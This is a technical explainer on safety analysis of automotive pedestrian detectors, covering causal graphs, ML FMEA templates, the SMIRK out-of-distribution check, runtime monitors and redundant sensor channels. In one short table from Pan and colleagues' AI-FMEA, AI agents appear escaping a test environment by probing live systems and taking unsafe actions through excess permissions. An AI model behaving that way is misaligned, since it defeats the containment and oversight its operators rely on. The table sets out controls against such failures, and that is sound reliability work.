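Engineers can separate these explanations by changing only the bicycle. In a simulator, they could render each scene with and without a bicycle, keeping the person, posture, clothing, position and light the same. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the detector misses 70 people only when the bicycle is present and 10 only when it is absent. The bicycle then raises the miss rate by 6 percentage points in these scenes. A person in a riding posture without a bicycle looks strange, which could itself cause misses, so the engineers should also compare people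 standing with and without a bicycle beside them. A smaller set of comparisons on a test track would show whether the effect also occurs in real images.

This experiment would show that the bicycle is a triggering condition, but not why the network has the weakness. If the team suspects a lack of training images of cyclists, it can retrain one copy of the network with extra images of cyclists and another with the same number of extra images of pedestrians. If only the first copy improves on new images of cyclists, this supports the suspected cause. If both improve, this would suggest that more images of people help in general, as the new faces did for the head-position network.

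### Fog as a common cause

The same problem arises when two errors tend to occur together. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and 10% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Suppose also that the two sensors miss people independently within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
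| Fog | 10% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Overall | 100% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 0.618% |

When the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar also misses the person in about 13% of cases (0.618 / 4.8), compared with 2.4% when the camera finds the pedestrian. These figures alone do not show that camera errors cause lidar errors.

If the engineer switches the camera off in randomly chosen encounters, the lidar still misses 2.9% of pedestrians, because switching off the camera does not create fog. The 13% figure is a conditional probability, P(lidar misses | camera misses), while the 2.9% figure is the result of an intervention, P(lidar misses | do(camera misses)). Improving the camera would reduce joint misses but would not improve the lidar.

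If the team ignored fog and multiplied the two overall miss rates, it would expect 139 joint misses per 100,000 encounters instead of 618. If the car did not drive in fog, the rate would fall to 20.

### From a fault tree to a causal graph

Gansch, Putze and colleagues apply this distinction to perception in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. A causal Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. To calculate the effect of an intervention on a node, engineers remove the arrows leading into it, set it to the chosen value, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged.

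In one of the paper's examples, weather affects both the brightness of an object and the detector's miss rate. The table compares the miss rate observed at each brightness with the miss rate that would result if engineers set the brightness. Both columns follow from the probabilities in the paper's appendix.

| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
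| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

Bright objects have the lowest observed miss rate because 82.5% of them appear in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. To calculate the effect of setting the brightness, engineers weight the miss rates by how common each kind of weather is overall:

P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | high, weather)

This gives 0.6 × 4% (sun) + 0.3 × 8% (rain) + 0.1 × 10.5% (snow) = 5.85%. An engineer who relied on the observed rates would brighten the images before detection. Gansch and colleagues calculate that this would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

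The main example is a system with two sensors and a fusion component that combines their results. The analysis begins with a fault tree, in which a small or largely hidden object can trigger a weakness in the first sensor, while the second has trouble only when an object is far away in dense traffic. The sensors miss 1.4% and 0.84% of objects. The tree treats these misses as independent, so multiplying the two rates gives about 1.2 joint misses per 10,000 objects.

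To turn the tree into a causal graph, Gansch and colleagues add arrows between the triggering conditions, because one condition can affect another. Dense traffic, for example, makes it more likely that something hides an object. They also let nodes have more than two states, so an object can be "partly hidden", and replace the strict AND and OR rules with probabilities. They remove the nodes for each sensor's insufficiency, which they regard as aids to calculation rather than real causes. A team that uses such a graph alongside an FMEA therefore has to record the insufficiencies separately.

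The graph's tables give about 1.9 joint misses per 10,000 objects. Most of the increase comes from the second sensor's higher miss rate, which is 1.2% instead of 0.84%. Because traffic affects both sensors, joint misses are more common than they would be if the sensors were independent, but only by about 6%.

The choice between observation and intervention matters more when estimating the effect of occlusion. The overall miss rate is 2.5 times the rate for unoccluded objects, but removing all occlusion would reduce the overall rate only by a factor of 2.0, because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic.

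The graph can also show which route an effect takes. Dense traffic makes misses 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does. About 82% of this increase comes through the second sensor alone, only 2% comes through occlusion and the first sensor alone, and the rest comes from both routes acting together. In this example, making the second sensor more robust in dense traffic would help far more than dealing with the extra occlusion.

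Gansch and colleagues did not use data from a real system, so their results illustrate the method rather than the behaviour of actual sensors. The method also depends on the arrows in the graph. They recommend that experts draw the arrows first and that the probabilities then come from data. If the experts left weather out of the brightness example, the calculated effect of an intervention would equal the observed rate, and brightening the images would wrongly appear to help.

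### Using defect classes to direct tests

A team that suspects a cause can look for images that would expose it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts a method from software testing, in which engineers list recurring defect classes, such as division by zero, and write tests likely to reveal them. For a neural network, a defect class can be a kind of wrong output or a gap in the data.

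Their process starts with a measure of data quality and the defect class it addresses, such as missing combinations of weather and road type. If the test set falls short of the target, engineers add images to fill the gap and measure performance again. If the miss rate rises, the new images have exposed a weakness. They can then repeat the process with another measure.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on two networks. One recognises stop signs, and its miss rate rose from 3.33% to 32.6% when they added artificial snow to the images. The other marks railway tracks. Its test set covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the labels did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the average overlap between the marked and correct areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. High coverage of the listed labels is therefore little evidence of how a network will perform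 in unlisted conditions.

Adding artificial fog to the same images is also an intervention. Since nothing else changed, the fog must have caused the drop in detection performance. Real fog may look different, and it also changes how people drive and which headlights they use, so the size of the effect on the road is uncertain.

As with the night scenes earlier, engineers have to weight the miss rate in snow by how often the car drives in snow before using it for an occurrence rating. Sahu and Carlan also generated images to trigger combinations of activity inside the network that the test set had not produced, and the stop-sign network missed 98.33% of the signs in them. Some of these images may be unlike anything a camera could record, so engineers have to check for that before they use such a result in an FMEA.

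### Groups that nobody can name

One objection to HUDD and SAFE is that they find only causes people can name. An engineer has to recognise what the images share, but a network may react to a faint pattern in the sensor noise that no one notices. The evaluations have the same limitation, because the researchers chose the risky simulator settings in advance and the students picked their answers from a list.

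For head position, two of HUDD's groups matched none of the listed settings. Fahmy and colleagues looked at the images and found visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. Some groups for the open-eye network contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for. The program formed these groups without anyone having thought of the features beforehand, but a person still had to recognise them afterwards. To test whether the teeth caused the errors, the researchers could render the same faces with closed mouths.

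HUDD can select new images for retraining even if no engineer understands what a group of images has in common, because it chooses them by their distance from the group. SAFE depends more on human categories, because its features come from a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object chosen by people. It may therefore fail to separate images that differ only in ways unrelated to those objects.

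Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, could suggest descriptions that an engineer would not think of. But these descriptions would still be limited to what words can express, and a plausible one would need an intervention test like the one for the bicycle.

A team can enter an unnamed group of errors in the FMEA under a number, with sample images and the group's share of failures, and check after each retraining whether the errors persist. But the team can't exclude the condition from the operational design domain, because nobody can say which roads or weather the car should avoid.

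## FMEA applied to the training pipeline

The methods so far start with a detector's errors and look for their causes. A team can also start with the process that produces the detector and ask what could go wrong at each stage. Manufacturers do this for physical parts with a process FMEA. For example, a machine that glues lenses into cameras could apply too little glue, and a lens could later come loose in the car. The FMEA row for the gluing step would record this failure and its effect, along with a control such as weighing the glue on each unit.

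*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies process FMEA to machine learning (ML), treating the training pipeline as the production line and the trained model as its product. Its authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, lead author Paul Schmitt explained the underlying idea that a good process will produce a good model.

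### Steps, columns and guide words

The pipeline has eleven steps. The team requests data (step 1), collects it (2), imports it into a common store (3), checks it (4) and prepares it for training (5). It then trains the model (6), tunes its settings (7), analyses its performance (8), deploys it (9), validates it (10) and studies feedback from the field (11). Validation comes after deployment because "deploying" here means moving the model from the cloud to the vehicle's computer. That computer has less memory and processing power, so the team may have to adapt the model and must test it again before release.

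Schmitt and colleagues published a free template with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. A team using it adds the ratings and can change any entry. The table shows how the template's columns correspond to those of an ordinary process FMEA, with an invented example row about missing night images.

| Process FMEA | ML FMEA | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | ML pipeline step | Collect data requests |
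| Guide word | Unchanged | Missing |
| Failure mode | Failure mode of the ML model of interest | Incomplete training data |
| Cause | ML pipeline cause | The request does not mention night |
| Effect | Effect on the higher-level system or customer | The detector misses pedestrians at night, and the car does not brake |
| Current controls | ML pipeline best practice or process control | Review of the request by domain experts |
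| Severity, occurrence, detection | Unchanged | 10, 3, 2 |
| Risk priority number | Unchanged | 60 |
| Recommended action and owner | Unchanged | Add night images; head of data collection |

The paper's list of correspondences matches the ML cause column to the standard effects column. This is probably a mistake, because the template has a separate effects column and Schmitt, at Torc's event, described the third changed column as the cause column.

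The template uses guide words to find causes. In the preparation step, "missing" points to poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" to wrong scaling of the data, and "too little" to inadequate feature engineering (constructing useful inputs for the model). All three cause the same failure mode, insufficient preprocessing. For a data request, the same words could suggest no night images, night images from the wrong cities, or too few night images.

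### Night-time pedestrians

In an invented example, a company develops a pedestrian detector for a city car that will drive by day and night. Its engineers request 200,000 street images and specify the cities, the weather and the kinds of pedestrian, but not the time of day. The test drivers work day shifts in summer, so the images contain no pedestrians at night. The company sets aside some of these images for validation. The detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in them, and the company releases it. On the road, it misses 30% of pedestrians at night.

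The next table applies controls from the ML FMEA to this omission.

| Step | Control | Would it stop the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request data | Specify conditions such as time of day; consult domain experts | Yes, if they compare the request with the operational design domain |
| 2. Collect data | Sample diverse and representative scenes | Yes, if the team counts pedestrians by time of day |
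| 3. Import data | Automate the import | No, because all the requested files arrive |
| 4. Check data | Check file formats; look for outliers and missing values | No, because each daytime file is complete |
| 6. Train | Cross-validation | No, because every subset contains only daytime images |
| 8. Analyse | Use several metrics; study the errors | Only if the team lists results by time of day and notices that night is empty |
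| 10. Validate | Use independent data; test in the real world | Yes, if the tests include the night |
| 11. Study feedback | Monitor for changes in the data and in performance | No, but it could reveal the problem after release |

Cross-validation splits the data into several parts and trains the model repeatedly, each time testing it on a part left out of training. This can show that a model has merely memorised its training images, but it can't reveal that a condition is missing from the whole dataset.

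Some controls fail because they compare the data with the request, and the mistake is in the request. Monitoring during collection would only confirm that the drivers had delivered what the engineers asked for. If a few night images had entered the collection by chance, an outlier check might flag them as anomalies and the team might remove them, which would make the problem worse.

An independent test set can have the same gap as the training set. Schmitt and colleagues warn that testing on data derived from the training set can give false confidence, and they recommend collecting separate data. But a second team working from the same data request would also leave out night images. The test plan has to be based on the operational design domain, so that it includes night images even if the training request did not.

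A short night test would probably have been enough to expose this weakness. If the detector misses each pedestrian independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten on a dark test track is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A detector that misses 1% at night would find all ten about 90% of the time, so a small test can catch a large omission in the data but can't demonstrate a low miss rate.

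The omission also makes the detection rating of 2 in the first table too low, because that rating relies on the validation set, which can't reveal the missing condition. A 9 would be more realistic and would raise the priority number from 60 to 270. The detection rating for a data problem should therefore depend on whether the test data could have the same problem.

### General advice and missing steps

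Most entries in the template are general good practice. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that ML experts typically know the countermeasures already, but say that the experts use them to fix performance problems as they arise, without examining the whole pipeline for safety. The template's contribution is to organize this advice by pipeline step. It can work as a checklist and gives developers and safety assessors a common vocabulary.

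Because the wording is general, the team still has to do much of the analysis. For example, it has to work out for itself that "incomplete data" could mean missing night images. Some of the advice also has little to do with a detector in a car. The paper recommends cloud hosting to handle the effects of scaling up a deployed model, but cloud hosting can't replace a detector that has to run inside the vehicle.

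Some countermeasures also don't fit their causes. The template pairs wrong scaling with automated feature engineering, and inadequate feature engineering with keeping records of changes to the data. Swapping the two countermeasures would make more sense. For an unsuitable learning algorithm, the paper recommends tuning the model's settings. The better advice, from the conference slides by Schmitt and colleagues, is to train several kinds of model in the same way and compare them.

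One of the paper's vehicle examples concerns sensors whose clocks disagree. If a lidar's timestamps are off by 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a stationary pedestrian's measured position can be wrong by about 1.4 metres along the road. A team that uses lidar to label distances would then train its detector on wrong distances. Schmitt and colleagues recommend synchronising the sensors in real time and comparing their data. They also advise against letting a deployed model keep learning, because it could change after validation.

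None of the eleven steps is devoted to labelling, although wrong labels can cause both missed and phantom objects. One speaker at Torc's event used labelling as an example of what the method can reveal. After a detector fails, a team may conclude that it needs more training data when the real cause is a systematic labelling error, which adding images with the same error would not fix.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by adding a step for constructing the "ground truth", the correct answers used in training. It also added a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards in the whole system. In the night example, Step Zero would establish that the car drives after dark and could kill a pedestrian it fails to detect. Reviewers could then compare the data request with those findings.

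The template keeps the risk priority number, which the 2019 handbook replaced because a harmless failure can score higher than a lethal one. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), the latest issue of J1739, requires a documented reason and the customer's agreement for any deviation from the standard. A supplier bound by J1739 may have to replace the risk priority number column or justify keeping it.

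The occurrence rating is also difficult because a training pipeline produces only one model, so engineers can't count how often a fault occurs as they can count lenses with insufficient glue in a factory. The company copies the model to every car, so an incomplete data request affects all of them. Schmitt and colleagues initially left the rating columns unchanged. Their 2026 paper introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection to resolve ambiguities that arose in practice.

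A prefilled template can also lead a team to accept its entries without much thought. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), a separate standard that also covers software and processes, defines the result of an FMEA as improved designs and processes, not completed forms. In the night example, the result would be a changed data request and a night test.

### Applications since 2025

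The 2025 paper describes the method but does not apply it to a real model. Schmitt and colleagues planned to publish specific examples later. At the event that year, they reported that Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. They were also forming a group of organisations to compare their experience.

In the April 2026 paper, Schmitt and colleagues now call the method "proven" and illustrate the benefits of the added steps with applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. Their abstract gives no count of defects found or detector errors prevented. Schmitt and Krzysztof Pennar worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent evaluation.

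A controlled trial could measure the benefit more directly. Researchers could plant known defects in copies of a pipeline, for example by deleting the night images, shifting the lidar timestamps or altering some labels. Some teams would search for the defects with the template and others without it. If the teams with the template found more defects in the same time, this would be evidence that it helps. Researchers could then retrain the detector after each repair to measure how many missed pedestrians and phantoms the repair prevented.

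### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. According to Schmitt and colleagues, it lists FMEA "at the process level" among methods for modelling faults, but gives little guidance on how to carry one out. Elsewhere, they describe it as recommending a process FMEA for offline training, which takes place before release. ISO technical reports provide information and advice, not binding requirements. Annex D of ISO 21448 also describes the need to analyse offline training, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for analyses of the rigour applied to the ML pipeline.

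According to the speakers at Torc's event, a team following TR 5469 examines three stages of the AI system against six properties, then selects methods and sets criteria for each property. FMEA is one of the methods it can select. If the system doesn't meet the criteria, the team has more work to do. One speaker added that a process FMEA could also address sabotage, which ISO 21448 does not cover, such as someone deliberately mislabelling images.

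A completed FMEA table would not show that the team had done enough, although the conference slides suggest using it as evidence that the team developed the pipeline "with the highest level of rigor". When a listener asked how to judge the rigour of the countermeasures, co-author Bodo Seifert answered that the FMEA does not help with this, and that the required level has to come from analysing the whole system. In his example, engineers would start from a limit of 10 failures per billion hours and derive quality criteria for a set of 1,000 images. He gave no formula for converting wrong images into failures per hour, so a team would have to measure how much each kind of data error affects the detector.

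### A broader table for AI systems

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cover a much wider range of failures in a table they call AI-FMEA. It has twelve failure modes and applies to AI systems in general, including agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. Each row has a level, from 1 for a technical component to 4 for a network of agents or its governance. These are four of the rows, with shortened entries:

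| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the data | 1 | New users or sensors | More errors on fixed test cases | Monitoring; renewed evaluation |
| Tool failure | 1–2 | Timeouts; changed interfaces | Sudden rise in tool errors | Circuit breakers |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Excess permissions; unclear procedures | Attempt to run a destructive command | Independent approval; rollback |
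| Escape from a test environment | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; unintended network access | Probing of live systems | List of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

This breadth can help an organisation notice that a serious incident often involves several levels. It is less useful for comparing risks, because the rows mix technical faults with an agent's actions and weaknesses in supervision. The table has no columns for effect, severity or priority, although Pan and colleagues elsewhere approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity.

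The missing night data doesn't fit any row of Pan and colleagues' table well. Drift is the closest, but the conditions on the road have not changed, because the car was always going to drive at night. Monitoring for drift would also begin too late. Pan and colleagues mention missing training data in their text but don't give it a separate row.

Their advice on keeping evidence up to date would improve an ML FMEA. They argue that test results apply only to the exact system tested, and that a change to the model or its data requires new tests of the affected parts. If the company in the night example retrains its detector with night images, it should also repeat the daytime tests, because the new images may change how the detector performs by day.

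### Missed and phantom objects in a process table

A process table is most useful for errors that come from an identifiable omission or mistake. If night images are missing from the training data, the table can show where they should have entered the pipeline, who was responsible and which check could have revealed the gap. It can do the same for phantoms that result from a lack of empty crossings in the training images.

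Under the template, both omissions would count as incomplete data, although one leads to missed pedestrians and the other to phantom objects. The team therefore needs a separate row for each missing condition, with the expected error class in the effect column. It can then take the severity from the FMEA of the whole vehicle, as Schmitt suggested at Torc's event.

A process FMEA addresses the chance of a mistake in the training pipeline, such as an engineer forgetting to request night images. The table can't show how often the detector will make the resulting error, such as missing pedestrians at night. Only tests of the detector can measure that rate.

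A sound process can also produce detectors that make different errors. Feifel and colleagues trained copies of each detector type that differed only in their random starting values. For at least one type, some copies missed a nearby pedestrian even at the lowest confidence threshold, while others found everyone. A process table for that type would be the same for every copy.

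## Catching detector errors while the vehicle drives

A detector from a well-run training pipeline will still miss some pedestrians and report some phantoms, so operation-time measures have to deal with these errors. To fill in the FMEA column for these measures, a team needs to know which errors a measure catches, what share of them it catches, and which new errors it causes. The open research project SMIRK published enough data to work out all three for one kind of measure.

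### SMIRK's chain of checks

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, test results and a complete safety case for its perception. They limited the operational design domain to a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

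The system decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time to a collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the detector.
2. The detector, a YOLOv5 network, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution check compares that part of the image with the training images.
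4. A rule engine rejects physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes.

The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It rebuilds images well if they resemble its training images and badly otherwise. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not separate a pedestrian from a pyramid because the background made up most of the picture, so they switched to the area inside the detector's box.

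The check runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can remove a phantom but can't recover a missed person. This design fits the project's hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues considered both hazards potentially fatal, but rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless emergency braking as almost uncontrollable. In a driverless car, no driver could brake for the missed pedestrian, so the team would have to reconsider the design.

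### What the check caught and what it cost

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK's perception on figures that were not in the training images: a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, cubes and pyramids. The table compares the results with the project's numerical requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
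| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows give percentages of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would not reach 100% in the first row. Of the images with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian within 80 metres in 99.9%, or 98.0% with the check.

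On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false positives. The check cut them from 330 to 23, a diagnostic coverage of 93%, and rejected every cube and pyramid. The remaining false positives were badly placed bounding boxes in images of real pedestrians, where braking would have been correct.

The same check raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. It added nine misses for every false positive it removed, although this ratio reflects a test set in which 97% of the images contained a pedestrian. All 2,762 new misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the road worker. The training images had contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. A check that rejects unfamiliar objects can also reject people who look unfamiliar, whom a detector is already more likely to miss.

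The new misses also tended to occur in consecutive frames. With the check, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share was six times as high. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection can stop the car from braking at all.

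For the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test tables allow 3%. Under the 1% limit, the detector fails the false-positive requirement without the check and the requirement on sequences of misses with it, so neither configuration meets every requirement.

In 25 simulated approaches to a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time. It avoided a collision in 23 of them, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres away. It never braked for a test shape. Only four of the 25 approaches involved the road worker, so these runs were unlikely to reveal that problem.

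The 100% coverage of cubes and pyramids also has limited support, because those images come from 40 scripted runs. Even if the detector had been fooled in all 40, the result would be compatible with the check failing on up to 7% of such objects. Real roads also have bollards, bins and statues, which look more like people than cubes do.

### Readable rules for unreliable conditions

An out-of-distribution check can flag an image without showing what is unusual about it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to learn human-readable conditions. They ran a published detector on images from BDD100k, a large collection of American street scenes. For each image, they recorded whether the detector missed an object, along with the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, sharpness and similar properties. They used 6,127 images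 for learning and 2,626 for testing.

Their program groups similar conditions around a typical example, called a prototype. It calculates how strongly an image belongs to a group:

μ = 1 / (1 + *d*² / σ²)

*d* is the image's distance from the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. The membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong partly to more than one group. For example, an image taken at dusk can belong partly to a day group and partly to a night group.

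The program found ten rules, two of which predict unreliable detection. One covers very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other covers certain images of city streets under an overcast daytime sky. The second rule is surprising because another rule predicts reliable detection on overcast city streets at dawn or dusk. The reason may be that streets are busier by day, so the images contain more objects for the detector to miss.

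Salvi and colleagues excluded both conditions from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the test images. They then used the rules as a monitor on the remaining images and compared the rules with other classifiers. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car in the region ahead. The shares of hazardous misses below are calculated from their published figures.

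| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3.2% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

None of the monitors clearly beat chance. The fuzzy rules raised few false alarms but caught none of the hazardous misses. There were only about 11 of these, so a monitor that flagged 3.2% of images at random would probably have caught none either. The neural network caught the most, but it also raised an alarm for most harmless images.

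Salvi and colleagues argue that the rules had little left to catch because the worst conditions had already been excluded. Yet the detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the remaining images, and the rules flagged only about 4% of those images. Differences between the monitors may also come partly from differences in the test images. The hazardous misses that a monitor catches and those it lets through should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57% of images.

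The rules are more clearly useful before release, when an engineer can read them, question the one about overcast days, and test it with more images. The experiment gives no evidence that the rules prevent collisions while the car is driving.

### Checks over time

Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* recommends a separate monitor that checks whether a network's inputs and outputs are plausible. The monitor can, for example, compare successive frames, because real objects move continuously. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimetres between frames. If the pedestrian's bounding box jumps 3 metres between frames, the implied speed is 108 km/h, so the monitor can reject the new position.

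The same reasoning can reveal some misses. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead on an open road can't vanish in a tenth of a second, so if the box disappears, the detector has probably lost the person. In an example from Salvi and colleagues, the tracker keeps a stopped car for nine missed frames before dropping it, and five more misses make a crash unavoidable. At ten frames per second, a warning when the tracker drops the car comes half a second before that point, and a warning at the third consecutive miss would come 1.1 seconds before it.

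This check cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector has never found. It also relies on the tracker matching the boxes to the right person, and it must allow for people who go out of view, for example behind a parked van.

### Enlarging the boxes

Sometimes the detector finds a pedestrian but draws the box too small or too far to one side. The car may then treat the uncovered part of the person as free road. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) proposes enlarging every box to compensate. Engineers measure how much each predicted box in the training images must grow to contain the labelled box, and they keep the largest width and height factors (1.9 and 1.2 in the paper's example). While the car drives, the software enlarges every box by these factors.

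In the earlier overlap example, the detector drew a box of 100 by 200 pixels 30 pixels too far to the right. Widening it by 30 pixels on each side, a factor of 1.6, would cover the pedestrian. The paper's factors enlarge the box to 190 by 240 pixels, which also covers the pedestrian but lowers the IoU from 0.54 to 0.44. An evaluation with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the original box, which leaves part of the pedestrian uncovered, and reject the enlarged one. Cheng and colleagues use similar cases to argue that a higher IoU doesn't necessarily mean a safer detection.

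They also wrote their safety argument as logical formulas and checked it with a theorem prover. In the first version, they assumed that the training images represent the operational design domain and that the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in those images. The proof failed because they had not stated that the labels cover the pedestrians. It succeeded once they added this assumption and a simple rule about one box containing another.

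It still depends on the very strong assumption that whatever holds for every training image also holds for every image on the road. A statistical version would be more realistic. If engineers measure the factors on 9,999 boxes, and the next box comes from the same mix of scenes, the chance that it needs a larger width factor than all the others is at most 1 in 10,000. They should measure on images that were not used in training, because the network's boxes fit the training images better than new ones.

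Larger boxes also have drawbacks. With the factors of 1.9 and 1.2, each box covers 2.28 times its original area, and the box of someone waiting on the pavement may reach into the lane. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a pedestrian 30 metres away will appear to be 25 metres away. Enlarging boxes also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

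### Comparing the camera with radar or lidar

A second sensor can detect a person the camera missed, but the benefit depends on how the software combines their detections. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent errors, each missing 1% of pedestrians and reporting a phantom in 1% of empty scenes.

| The car brakes if | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report an object | 1.99% | 0.01% |
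| Either sensor reports an object | 0.01% | 1.99% |

SMIRK doesn't brake when its radar finds an object but its camera finds no pedestrian, even though this disagreement is the best available sign that the camera missed one. If the car braked for every object the radar found, it would respond to these misses, but it would also brake for steel plates and bridges. A compromise is to lower the camera detector's confidence threshold where the radar reports an object, so that a low-confidence pedestrian detection there counts.

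Any such comparison works only if the second sensor can detect the person. Borg and colleagues gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, so SMIRK's results don't measure how often a real radar would miss a child or someone beside a metal barrier. The software must also match the radar echo to the right part of the image, which requires accurate sensor alignment and synchronised clocks. Most importantly, the two sensors must not miss the same people.

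### When two channels share a cause

Suppose again that two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, that always affects both. This cause alone makes both channels miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Chance overlap among the remaining misses raises the total to about 1 in 925.

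The second channel's diagnostic coverage of the first channel's misses falls from 99% to 89%. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

| Channels | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

By the same calculation, engineers gain more from reducing shared misses than from reducing each channel's separate misses. Halving the shared misses improves the two-channel rate to about 1 in 1,700, while halving the separate misses improves it only to about 1 in 980.

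To measure this dependence, engineers have to count how often the second channel finds a person whom the first has missed. They can't calculate it from the overall miss rates. To show with 95% confidence that the second channel finds at least 99% of the people the first misses, they need about 300 independent misses by the first channel, all caught by the second. If the first channel misses 1% of pedestrians, collecting 300 misses takes about 30,000 encounters.

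### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a study of driverless freight trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) relied heavily on independence between detection channels. They wanted to show that cameras could detect obstacles on the track with fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. They assumed that a single channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that no current method misses fewer than 2%.

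Their design combines two channels in a module, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three such modules watch the track, and the train brakes unless all three agree that it is clear. A dangerous miss therefore requires all six channels to fail at once. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, the rate is:

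(2 / 24) × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than required, a result that comes from multiplying the six miss rates together. On the same figures, a single module would have about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵), more than a thousand times the limit.

The result is very sensitive to shared causes. At two demands per day, the limit allows all six channels to miss together in about 1.2 of every million demands. A cause that affects all six would reach that rate on its own if it accounted for only 1 in 33,000 of a channel's misses. A fallen tree that resembles the ballast, or a grey car at dusk, could plausibly cause six cameras viewing the same scene to miss together.

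Gleirscher and colleagues recognise weather as a common cause. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become uniform or noisy and to report a fault, which stops the train. For other causes, they propose that engineers identify the pixels each channel relied on and test statistically whether the two sets are independent. They report no results, and the test would be hard to interpret because two channels that correctly recognise the same obstacle should rely on some of the same pixels. Counting joint misses would be more direct, but showing a rate below 1.2 in a million takes about 2.5 million independent obstacles.

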